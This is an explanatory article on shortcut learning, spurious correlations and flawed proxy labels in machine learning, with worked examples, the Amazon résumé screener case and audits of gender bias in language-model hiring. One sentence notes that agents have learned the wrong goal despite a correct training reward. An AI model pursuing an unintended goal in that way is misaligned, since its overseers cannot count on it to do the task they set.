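# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations in deployed machine learning models

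## What a shortcut is and how a model can pass its tests with one

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine learning model bases its answers on a cue that its makers did not intend, but that works well enough for the model to pass its tests. A program meant to recognise cows, for instance, may respond to grass. The fault does most damage once the model is used in a hospital or a hiring office, where the cue may no longer predict the right answer and often nobody checks each answer against the truth.

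### The basic terms

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written instructions. Each example consists of features, which are the model's input, and a label, which is the answer that goes with them. In a spam filter, the words and sender of an email are features, and "spam" or "not spam" is the label. Training automatically searches for a rule that turns features into labels with as few errors as possible on those examples.

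A model could do well on its training examples just by memorizing them. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training, usually chosen at random, and score the finished model on those. The examples in this held-out test are new to the model, but they come from the same source as the training examples.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It misleads when one answer is rare. In a town where it rains one day in fifty, a forecaster who always says "dry" is right 98% of the time. Many researchers therefore report the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.9 means that in nine out of ten random pairs of one rainy day and one dry day, the forecaster gave the rainy day the higher chance of rain. A perfect forecaster gets 1 and a guesser gets 0.5. A forecaster who always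 says "dry" also gets 0.5, because a tie counts as half.

Two more terms help explain why a model can pass its tests and then fail after deployment. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. For example, a commuter who learned in August how long the drive to work takes will be late in September, when schools reopen and traffic increases. A confounder is a third factor that influences both the cue and the outcome, which makes them correlated. Among primary-school children, those with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more years of lessons. Shoe size would therefore predict reading ability fairly well in any primary school, although giving children larger shoes would not improve their reading.

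### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The standard example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team collects 500 photographs of each animal. Cows mostly graze and camels mostly live in deserts, so 475 of the cows (95%) stand on grass and 475 of the camels stand on sand. The other 25 cows are on sand and the other 25 camels are on grass.

A rule that uses only the background, labeling grass as cow and sand as camel, is right on 950 of the 1,000 photographs. If the team holds out a random fifth of them for testing, that fifth will have about the same proportions, so the rule will score about 95% there too, with an AUC of 0.95. The team would need photographs with a different mix of backgrounds to detect the problem. The table compares the background rule with a second invented rule, which uses the animal's shape and makes some mistakes on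 blurred pictures.

| Rule | Held-out test | Backgrounds balanced (half of each animal on each ground) | Backgrounds swapped (95% of cows on sand, 95% of camels on grass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Animal's shape | 93% | 93% | 93% |

A team that chose between these two by the held-out test would choose the wrong one. The average also doesn't show where the errors fall, since the background rule gets every cow on grass right and every cow on sand wrong. A model that had learned nothing would score about 50% on the swapped pictures, so a score of 5% means that the model has firmly learned a rule that usually gives the wrong answer when the backgrounds are swapped.

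Real classifiers usually mix several cues, so their scores tend to fall less than this, but they show the same pattern. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a review that did much to establish the field's vocabulary, describes image classifiers that fail on a cow on a beach, and one that captioned an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

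The background rule is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that works on data like the training data but relies on a cue the model's makers did not intend. The link between grass and cows is a *spurious correlation*, a link between a cue and the answer that holds in the data collected but need not hold where the model is used. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but they require different evidence. The correlation is in the photographs, while the shortcut depends on the model, since another model trained on the same photographs might go by shape. Anyone who finds a suspicious link in a dataset therefore still has to show that the model relies on it.

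A held-out test is poor at revealing shortcuts. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists random splitting among the causes of shortcut learning, because it puts the same biases in both the training and test sets.

### The horse

The "Clever Hans" in that title was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher. In the early 1900s, Hans answered sums in public by tapping a hoof. A commission examined him in September 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not, and he also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. According to the Center for Inquiry (2013), Hans began tapping when the questioner stooped very slightly after asking, and stopped when the questioner straightened up at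 the correct number. On 9 December 1904, the commission announced that Hans could not reason and that people had trained him without meaning to.

Nobody had cheated, and the horse had a real skill at reading the questioner's posture. At an ordinary show, the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view, so the horse could answer correctly without calculating anything. A hundred more such shows would have produced more right answers without showing whether the horse could do arithmetic. Pfungst found out by separating the questioner's posture from the correct answer, just as the balanced photographs separate grass from cows.

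Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The apparent ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. The source is a personal communication, so the story is better used as an illustration than as a finding. They also borrow a rule of caution from comparative psychology, that researchers should not credit a model with a higher ability when a shortcut is enough to explain its performance.

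### Sorting rules by the tests they survive

Geirhos and colleagues introduce shortcuts with a toy experiment. They trained a small neural network, a model built from layers of simple arithmetic units, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that kept this arrangement. When the positions no longer matched the shapes, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use the object's position instead of its shape.

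They then sort all the rules that a model might follow according to how far each one gets:

- A rule may fail on the training pictures themselves. "Say star whenever there is a white pixel" is useless, since moons contain white pixels too.
- A rule may fit the training pictures and fail the held-out test. Such a rule overfits, and the pupil with the stolen answers is the plainest case. The held-out test exists to catch this.
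- A rule may pass the held-out test and fail on data that differ from the training data in some systematic way. These rules are the shortcuts.
- The intended rule passes the held-out test and also works on the different data.

In the toy example, at least three rules pass the held-out test. The network could classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars. More test pictures from the same source would not show which rule it uses. The training pictures don't determine which rule its makers intended either, since all three fit them. The available shortcuts also depend on the network's design. A convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut, because it applies the same detectors across the whole image.

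Models should be tested on different data, but each test can rule out only the shortcuts that rely on cues it changes. Randomising the sizes in the pictures, for example, would expose the pixel-counting rule but not the location rule.

A harder problem with testing on "different data" is that somebody has to say how different. Bell and Wang (2024) raise this objection against much of the field in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. No model works on every conceivable dataset, and one can always imagine a dataset in which a given correlation fails. If a correlation had to hold in all of them, every correlation would be spurious. Researchers who demand that a model generalise therefore have a particular range of conditions in mind, but they rarely state it. For example, pictures from another city and pictures from another continent are both natural tests of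 an image classifier, and the same model may pass one and fail the other.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", but they think people usually have clear expectations. For stars and moons that is surely true. It is less obvious in medicine, where, as they note, the aim may be to do better than human experts. A strange-looking cue that no doctor uses could be either an artefact of the scanner or a real sign of disease that doctors have missed.

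### Can a stable correlation be spurious?

Later surveys tried to tighten the definitions but disagreed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) defines shortcuts by reference to how a task is intended to be solved. A task maps a set of input features to a target, and the subset F_relevant contains the features relevant to the intended solution. The correlation c between a feature and the target ranges from 0 to 1, and it is spurious if the feature lies outside F_relevant, however large c is. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

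For the thousand invented photographs, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between background and animal is 0.9. Under this definition, it would be just as spurious at 0.2 or at 1, because whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. The paper's running example is a classifier that separates landbirds from waterbirds, in pictures where the background predicts the type of bird. The background is spurious if the classifier is meant to sort the birds by their bodies, but if it is meant to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird's body is the spurious one.

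Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish two origins of these links. Some exist in the world, as with waterbirds, which spend more time on water. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. More careful collection can remove the signature, but a perfectly representative sample of waterbirds would still show most of them on water.

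*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the rival definition. It describes a correlation between a label and an attribute of the input, such as the background, that is "non-predictive" of the label. The attribute must also occur with more than one label in the training set. Grass meets this second condition because 25 camels stand on it. The paper calls these correlations spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift, and the expanded survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), keeps that explanation.

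Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious, and the cow photographs support their objection. If all 500 cows stood on grass and all 500 camels on sand, grass would occur with only one label, so the formal definition in Ye and colleagues would no longer cover it. Yet this collection would be the worst to learn from, because the background rule would score 100% on the held-out test and the team would have no photograph on which it failed.

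A correlation that is stable in the world, not only in one dataset, is harder to classify. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon drives both, so they are correlated, though raising the tide would not light up the sky. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense because it is not causal. But it will still hold in future years, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well, so it is not spurious if the term means a correlation that tends to change. Under the definition in Steinmann and colleagues, the answer depends on what the model's makers asked for. If they wanted a tide forecast by any means available, moonlight is a relevant feature.

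Stability can be measured, at least in principle, by collecting photographs somewhere else. Relevance is a judgement, and F_relevant is hard to specify because developers turn to machine learning when they cannot spell out the intended rule. But past stability is little guide to what happens when somebody changes the surroundings. A cow detector that relies only on the ground might run for years on an Irish dairy farm without an error, but it would still be using a shortcut, and it would fail when the farmer spread sand in the yard. What matters for a model in use is whether anything maintains the correlation between the feature and the label in the place where the model works. Physics maintains the link between moonlight and tides, but nothing similar keeps cows on grass.

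Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers for the reasons given for calling a correlation spurious, and counted some papers under more than one reason. The most common was whether the correlation holds on new data (126 papers, 44%), followed by whether it is relevant to the task (104, 36%), whether it does harm (80, 28%), and whether a person would use it (53, 18%). Only 12 papers (4%) relied on cause and effect, the textbook criterion. The coders had to interpret wording that was often loose, but the gap between 126 and 12 is too wide for that to explain it.

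The vocabulary is also inconsistent. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods that were developed separately in related lines of work, under names such as *shortcut learning*, *simplicity bias* and *Clever Hans*. Some papers call the cue itself a "confounder". Steinmann and colleagues rightly advise against this, because in the school example the cue is shoe size and the confounder is age.

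### The best-known cases

Three frequently cited cases rest on very different kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions. Amazon built a résumé screener that came to favour men, which the public knows from a press report. A model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, which researchers discovered because the model was simple enough for them to read its rules. Models trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays picked up the marks of particular hospitals, which researchers discovered when the models scored lower on images from other hospitals. It is also unclear whether all three cases involved the wrong cue, since a model can also go wrong because the answers it learned from were the wrong ones.

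## Wrong cue or wrong label

In the cow example, the labels were correct, but the classifier failed because it relied on the grass. Suppose a hospital wants to give extra support to its sickest patients. It has no direct record of how ill each patient is, so it trains a model to predict what their care will cost. The model could use sensible inputs and predict every cost exactly but still pick the wrong patients, because the sickest patients may not have the highest costs.

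### Inputs, recorded labels and intended outcomes

X stands for the inputs, Y for the recorded label that the model learns to predict (the cost of care), and Y* for the outcome the model's makers want to know (how ill the patient is). Training and the held-out test use only X and Y. Y* is usually missing from the data, which is why the makers used Y instead.

A *spurious cue* is a part of the input X whose correlation with the label Y changes between settings, as the correlation between grass and the label "cow" does. A *flawed proxy label* is a Y that differs systematically from the intended target Y*, so even a perfect predictor of Y would be wrong about Y*.

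The word "systematic" matters because labels always contain some error. Measure Y and Y* in the same units and write Y = Y* + e, where e is the error. The best prediction of Y is its average among cases with the same inputs, written E[Y | X], and this average splits into two parts:

E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[e | X]

If a clerk mistypes bills at random, the errors average out to zero whatever the inputs are. The last term then disappears, and a model with enough data will predict the correct bills even though it learned from faulty ones. If the error varies with X, the last term stays and the model learns it too. More data of the same kind only makes the model learn the error more precisely.

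Social scientists have dealt with this gap for much longer than computer scientists have, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows their vocabulary. A construct is something that can't be observed directly, such as socioeconomic status, and its operationalization is the procedure used to measure it. Even height can be mismeasured. Men and women both overstate their height on dating sites, but men do it more often and by more, so averaging thousands of profiles would not remove the error. A more serious example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", which leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives a hiring example in which an employer measures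 the quality of employees by their average salary over the last three years, which builds existing pay gaps between men and women into the measure.

### A perfect predictor of the wrong thing

A hypothetical example illustrates how much damage a flawed label can do. Two groups of 100 patients are equally ill, with ten patients in each group at every score on an illness scale from 1 to 10. Care for patients in group A costs $1,000 per point. Patients in group B receive 30% less care for the same illness, so theirs costs $700 per point. A support programme gives its 50 places to the patients with the highest predicted costs.

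A perfect cost predictor gives a group A patient with an illness score of 7 a prediction of $7,000. A group B patient needs a score of 10, about 1.43 (1/0.7) times as high, to get the same prediction. The programme therefore takes 40 patients from group A (everyone with a score of 7 or more) and 10 from group B (those with a score of 10). It leaves out 20 group B patients with scores of 8 or 9 while admitting 10 group A patients with a score of 7.

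The usual tests would not reveal any of this, because the model's error on held-out patients is zero and its AUC for identifying expensive patients is 1. The model also does not need group membership as an input, since unusually low past bills for a given illness would indicate it.

Real hospital costs are messier than these, but the mechanism is the same. US health systems used an algorithm with this kind of fault to choose patients for extra care, and auditors found the fault by comparing the algorithm's scores with the patients' health.

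### Four ways to tell the failures apart

External validation tests a model on data from a place or time that contributed nothing to training. It is good at exposing a spurious cue if the cue's link to the label differs at the new place, but poor at exposing a flawed label. If group B also receives 30% less care at a second hospital, the cost predictor will get a perfect score there too, because the labels contain the same mistake. If the gap at the second hospital is only 10%, group B's bills will be higher than predicted and the team will notice an error. But the obvious fix, retraining on the new bills, would produce a perfect predictor of costs that still puts group B 10% behind.

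A model that relies on a spurious cue is still right wherever it scores well, as the cow detector was on the Irish dairy farm, provided the label is sound. But a model scored against a flawed label can get a perfect score and still give wrong answers.

Comparing a model with its competitors may not help either. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably agree with other risk scores that also use arrests, and that this agreement would give a false sense of security. Among other checks, they recommend testing whether a score predicts things that should be related to the construct but weren't used to build the score. They call this predictive validity and distinguish it from the out-of-sample prediction that computer scientists usually test. For the hospital, it would mean comparing how ill patients from the two groups are when their predicted costs are the same. This requires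 measuring illness in at least a sample of patients, which the held-out test doesn't require.

More varied data can stop a model from relying on a wrong cue. Enough photographs of camels on grass would make the background a poor predictor of the label. But adding ten more hospitals with the same 30% gap would not help group B. Adding hospitals without the gap would help somewhat, because it would shrink the average gap that the model learns. However, if the inputs reveal which hospital a patient attends, the model can learn each hospital's gap separately.

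Removing an input can help with either a wrong cue or a wrong label. Cropping out the background deprives the cow classifier of its shortcut. With a flawed label, removal leaves the label as wrong as before but can still improve the predictions. Suppose the hospital hides everything that reveals a patient's group, so that the model receives only the illness score. Its most accurate prediction is then $850 per point for every patient, halfway between the figures for the two groups.

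| Inputs to the cost model | Average error in predicted cost | Places for group A | Places for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness and group | $0 | 40 | 10 |
| Illness only | $825 | about 25 | about 25 |

The model that predicts costs less accurately ranks the patients perfectly by illness. A team that compared the two models on held-out bills would choose the other one, which excludes group B.

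Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, identify when leaving out an input improves a model's predictions of the intended outcome. This happens if, among cases that are alike on all the other inputs, the input goes up with the recorded label but down with the intended outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the model's prediction is linear in that input. If the label differs from the intended outcome only by independent random noise, the usual advice to include more inputs holds.

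Their main example is neighbourhood and arrest. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where the police make many more arrests per offence, so that person has probably committed fewer offences. If neighbourhood has little influence on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future. But they are more likely to be arrested again, because the heavy policing continues while past offending only partly predicts future offending. Adding neighbourhood to a model that predicts arrests from past arrests therefore makes it better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime.

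It is hard to tell whether this holds for real defendants. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, but they had to simulate later offending because nobody observes it. Leaving out the arrest location helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age and record, but hurt when they assumed that these people offended sufficiently more. The arrest data cannot show which assumption is true.

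They tested the idea more directly on a synthetic copy of the data from the health-cost audit, which includes measures of health. They compared a cost model with 150 inputs to one with 128, which left out demographics and past costs. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. This is decent evidence that removing inputs can help when the label is flawed, although the count of chronic diseases includes only those that were diagnosed.

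Finally, a better outcome measure would not help the cow classifier, because a zoologist could relabel all 1,000 photographs without changing a single label. It would directly fix the hospital's model, which could keep all its inputs and still rank the patients correctly if it learned from illness scores instead of bills. But the hospital would first have to decide what it wants to measure. The patients who would benefit most from extra support may not be the sickest, and Jacobs and Wallach note that programmes of this kind simply assume that they are.

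### When the treatment changes the outcome

Some models fail even though the cue is genuine and the label is accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients in the last stage of cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped.

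Using invented numbers again, suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. While everyone receives treatment, the model's AUC is 0.65. After the hospital starts to follow the model, 20 more patients die and the AUC rises to 0.75, because the survival gap between the two groups has widened. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

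Checking calibration, meaning whether about 40% of patients with a predicted survival of 40% do survive, would reveal the change in these numbers but not whether it was good or bad. If a model directs an effective treatment to high-risk patients who previously went without, fewer of them die than predicted, so its calibration and AUC both get worse because it is helping. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes, so it was useless for the treatment decision.

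The proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody. In the accompanying simulations, which use effect sizes the researchers consider reasonable, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Good monitoring figures can therefore accompany harm, but simulations cannot show how often this happens in real hospitals.

The outcome in this example is *treatment-affected*, meaning the care the model is supposed to guide has already changed it. One could try to treat such cases as flawed labels, as Tal (2023) does in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, using ideas from metrology, the science of measurement. Doctors want to know how patients would fare if all of them received the same care, but records show how patients fared under the care each one got. On this account,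 the model that rated asthma as a sign of lower risk had learned from correctly counted deaths, but asthmatics had survived because they received more care. Y is then survival under actual care, Y* is survival under equal care, and the two differ systematically.

That describes the asthma case well, though asthma also looks like a spurious cue there, because its link with survival would break if doctors followed the model and stopped giving the extra care. It fits the radiotherapy case less well. Everyone in the historical records received radiotherapy, so the records already showed survival under equal care, and the model still directed treatment to the wrong patients. The hospital needed the difference between survival with and without radiotherapy, which is 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and zero for slow-growing ones. Tal allows for this by saying that doctors may need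 to compare several such predictions. But better record-keeping will not supply them, because no patient both receives a treatment and goes without it. The hospital would need either a trial or records from other hospitals that left some of these patients untreated, with defensible assumptions about how the doctors there chose whom to treat.

### When an input predicts the label's errors

Wrong cues and wrong labels are hardest to tell apart when an input predicts the errors in the labels. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) discusses models that predict strokes from health records. A stroke enters the records only if the patient has symptoms and seeks care, and a doctor orders tests and diagnoses it. The inputs that predicted a recorded stroke included sinusitis and a past colonoscopy. Neither is a plausible cause of strokes, but people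 who see a doctor about a blocked nose are probably also more likely to see one about a numb arm, and so to have a stroke recorded.

Sinusitis is irrelevant to the intended task, so a model that relies on it takes a shortcut as Steinmann and colleagues define it. Sinusitis also predicts the error in the label, because strokes go unrecorded more often among people who avoid doctors. The cue and the label are therefore both wrong, but sinusitis is predictive because of the label's error. If researchers scanned a random sample of people for strokes, whether or not they had reported symptoms, and trained the model on the results, sinusitis should lose most of its predictive value. Deleting sinusitis from the inputs would help much less, because colonoscopies and other routine visits carry the same information. Inputs that stand in for an omitted one in this way are *proxy features*. A résumé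 screener trained on a firm's past hiring would have the same problem if the firm had favoured men, since gender would then predict the error in the label.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also stress that health records mismeasure the inputs as well as the label, which limits how far removing inputs can help. In the example with 200 patients, hiding the group worked so well because the illness scores were correct. Suppose doctors also record 30% less illness in group B, so that a true score of 10 is recorded as 7. Care then costs $1,000 per *recorded* point in both groups. A model given only recorded illness would predict every bill exactly and give group A 40 places and group B 10, just as before, even though it has no suspicious input left to remove.

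Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from mismeasured proxy variables is distinct from other kinds of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. It does seem harder to detect, because the test data repeat the label's mistake. But it can overlap with other kinds of bias, because in cases like the stroke example a bad label also produces the misleading cue.

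### Are both failures just bad data?

Wrong cues and wrong labels can be treated as one problem, data unfit for its use, though this is a simplification. Steinmann and colleagues come close to this view. They treat every dataset as a distorted view of the real world and list measurement error among the sources of spurious correlations. The view also has a formal basis. A model learns how inputs X relate to recorded labels Y in the training data, but its users need to know how X relates to the true target Y* where they work. Any mismatch between the two relationships can cause failures, whether it comes from a wrong cue, such as grass, or a wrong label, such as bills.

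This is a fair description and fits the stroke case well, but it is too vague as advice. The team with the cows needs new photographs, though its labels are fine, while the hospital needs new labels for the patients it already has. Neither model would improve if the first team relabeled its cows and the hospital collected bills from elsewhere.

There may also be nothing wrong with the data. Tal argues that the bias he describes would persist even if labels perfectly reflected the medical reality behind them. The imaginary radiotherapy records could be complete, accurate and representative and still mislead the hospital. Such records are "unfit" only in the sense that they measure something other than what the hospital wanted to know. Someone then has to work out what they do measure, which requires separating Y from Y* again.

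Jacobs and Wallach offer a more useful way to unify the two. They treat a model's score as a measurement that can be more or less valid. A cow score that rises with the amount of grass lacks what they call discriminant validity, because it partly measures something else. An illness score based on costs lacks content validity, because cost reflects access to care as well as health. Both are failures of validity, but each has its own test. The approach has since spread beyond medicine and courts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' output, where the recorded label may itself come from a model.

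Correcting the label does not guarantee a sound model. In some experiments, agents learned the wrong goal even though the training reward was correct. But if a team can check only one thing first, it should check the label, because every later test of the model uses the label as the correct answer.

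## A press report on Amazon's résumé screener

In 2014, Amazon set up a team to automate its search for new staff. The team built software that gave job candidates one to five stars, and by 2015 the company had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. Almost everything the public knows about the project comes from one Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the work.

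According to these people, the team worked in Edinburgh, grew to about a dozen, and made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. The models learned some 50,000 terms from résumés that applicants, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants have, such as writing code. The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. One person said the software favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

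Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms. But the sources said the models might still find another discriminatory way to sort people. By early 2017 the company had disbanded the team because executives had lost hope in the project.

Besides the gender problem, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the sources described its results as almost random. "Shortcut" is an awkward word for this case, because a shortcut works on data like the training data, and Dastin reports no test that Amazon's models passed. Near-random results are still compatible with gender bias, since software can rank people almost at random on merit and consistently mark down résumés that contain a particular word.

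It is also unclear how much the tool affected anyone. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts could be true if Amazon used "evaluate" to mean formal assessment.

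### Why deleting a word does not remove gender

Suppose a résumé contains ten cues, each 1.5 times as common among women as among men. Starting from even odds, any one cue raises the chance that the writer is a woman only from 50% to 60%. But if the cues are independent within each gender, the ratios multiply, and all ten together raise the odds to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, which is a 98% chance. Even in a pool with four men for every woman, the odds would be about 14 to 1.

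Few résumés are so one-sided. If each cue appears on 60% of women's résumés and 40% of men's, a typical woman's résumé has six of the ten cues and lacks four. Because a missing cue points to a man as strongly as a present one points to a woman, the odds that the résumé is a woman's are only 2.25 to 1. Someone who guessed gender from ten such cues would be right about 73% of the time, or about 98% with a hundred cues. Real terms overlap, since a person who lists netball may also list the netball club, so a hundred of them carry less information than a hundred independent cues, but Amazon's models had 50,000 terms.

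A screener can penalize women without inferring anyone's gender. In the simplest kind, each term has a weight, and a résumé's score is the sum of the weights of its terms. If women did worse on the outcome the model was trained to predict, and nothing else on the résumé accounts for the gap, terms that women use more often tend to get lower weights. Setting the weight of "women's" to zero doesn't change the other weights. Retraining the model without the word may even increase the penalty on terms that usually accompany it, because they are now the best remaining predictors of the gap.

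*Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman, 2018) lists postcodes, languages spoken and membership of a Black student union as features that could also separate candidates by race. An employer could delete all of these, but some are relevant to the job. A hospital that removes languages spoken from its screener's inputs can no longer use it to find nurses who speak Spanish.

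Developers can check how much information about gender remains in the edited résumés by training a second model to predict gender from them. If that model does much better than chance, the information is still there, although this doesn't prove that the screener uses it. The sources in the Amazon report described a risk that the models would learn substitutes for the deleted terms, but did not claim to have seen this happen. It is unclear whether the finding about verbs came before or after the edits.

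### Past hiring or resemblance

Dastin does not fully describe the label Amazon's models were trained on, so it is unclear whether they had a wrong cue or a wrong label. He writes that the models learned from patterns in past résumés. His sources describe the tool's job somewhat differently. One wanted it to pick the best five out of 100 résumés, while others said the goal was to crawl the web for people worth recruiting.

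The label may have been whether past applicants were hired. Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied, all equally able, and recruiters hired 10% of each group. Most of the hires would be men (80, against 20 women), but women and men would have had the same chance of being hired, so nothing in this data would lead a model that predicts hiring to penalise the word "women's". If the label was hiring, then, the usual explanation of the Amazon case, that the model learned from mostly male résumés, is not enough.

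The penalty would appear if recruiters had hired women at a lower rate, say 5%. The label would then be a flawed proxy, and the word "women's" would predict the label's errors, as sinusitis did in the stroke records. Collecting 600 more women's résumés would not help if recruiters had hired those women at 5% too.

The models may instead have scored how closely a candidate resembled past applicants or employees. Goodman, who worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, reads the case this way, though Dastin doesn't say so. Suppose the team trained a model to separate 1,000 résumés of past engineering applicants, 200 of them from women, from 1,000 résumés of other people, half of them women. If one woman in ten writes "women's" and no man does, the word appears on 20 résumés in the first group and 50 in the second. A résumé containing the word is then 2.5 times as likely to come from the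 second group, so the model would count the word against a candidate even if no recruiter had ever treated a woman unfairly.

Under this reading, the word is a spurious cue, like the grass. Every label is correct, since the engineering applicants did apply for engineering jobs, and more balanced data would remove the penalty. With 500 women in the engineering pile, the word would appear 50 times in each pile. But the labels would still be a problem, because having applied to Amazon is a poor proxy for being good at the job. The model would give a high score to anyone who wrote like an applicant, including the many applicants Amazon had rightly rejected.

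The goal of crawling the web for candidates and the recommendations of unqualified people fit a label based on resemblance slightly better than one based on past hiring, but many other faults could produce bad recommendations. The 500 models may not all have used the same label. Commentators who present the case as proof that a machine learned from biased recruiters are assuming a label that nobody has confirmed.

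### What one report can support

Dastin's report is good evidence that Amazon built the tool, that people inside the company found the gender penalties, and that the company abandoned the project. The report is detailed, and Amazon had a chance to respond. The company declined to comment on the technology's challenges, neither confirming nor denying them.

The report supports little beyond that, because Amazon published neither the models nor the data. Nobody outside Amazon knows whether "women's" lowered a candidate's rating by a tenth of a star or three stars, how many of the 500 models penalised it, or whether any woman missed an interview as a result. The sources may have known, but they gave no figures. The finding about verbs comes from one person.

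Retellings have also simplified why the project ended. Goodman, writing two days after the report, says Amazon dropped it after a year because programmers could not fix the bias. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* likewise states that the company gave up because it could not be sure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways. Dastin's sources did raise that worry, but they said the project ended because executives had lost hope and the results were nearly random.

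### The tank detector

The story of the tank-detecting neural network has no original report to check retellings against. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did perfectly on held-out photographs, then failed on a new set. Somebody eventually noticed that the tank photographs were taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

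*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story from several decades, found no original source. The versions differ in most details, including whether the tanks are American or Soviet and whether the sun shines on the tanks or on the empty woods. In one version, the photographs differ because a laboratory developed the two rolls of film differently, not because of the weather.

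The essay traces the story to a probable origin in the early 1960s, when Kanal and Randall built a system at Philco-Ford to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. About fifty years later, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting, after a talk on a tank-detecting network, that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The link between that talk and Kanal and Randall's work is the essay's inference. There is no sign that anyone confirmed Fredkin's suggestion. Kanal remembered the project as a success, but he could not publish the results because the Army agency that paid for it classified the final reports.

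*Detecting Tanks*, another search for the source, points out that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" when they printed it in 1992. Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he told the story in his book the same year. Over the course of thirty years, people had apparently come to report a question from the audience as a finding.

The Amazon case is much better supported than the tank story. The report gives dates and a place, the company answered questions, and the reporter knew who his sources were, although his readers don't. The tank story is fine as an illustration of a shortcut, but it should not count as an instance of one.

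### Paired résumés and language models

Many employers could now ask a general-purpose language model to screen résumés, and outsiders can test these models without anyone's permission. The standard method is a paired audit, in which researchers write two résumés that are identical except for the name and check whether the model's answers differ. Economists have long sent such pairs to human employers. Researchers don't need to know the correct answer, because candidates who differ only in name should get the same one.

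In the largest recent example, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan used about 6,000 real US postings for entry-level jobs. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. For gender, they compared 48,048 pairs per model across 13 models. The table gives the share of candidates each model accepted and the gap between men and women in percentage points.

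| Model | Share accepted | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 1.92 in favour of men |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | No clear gap |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 45% | No clear gap |
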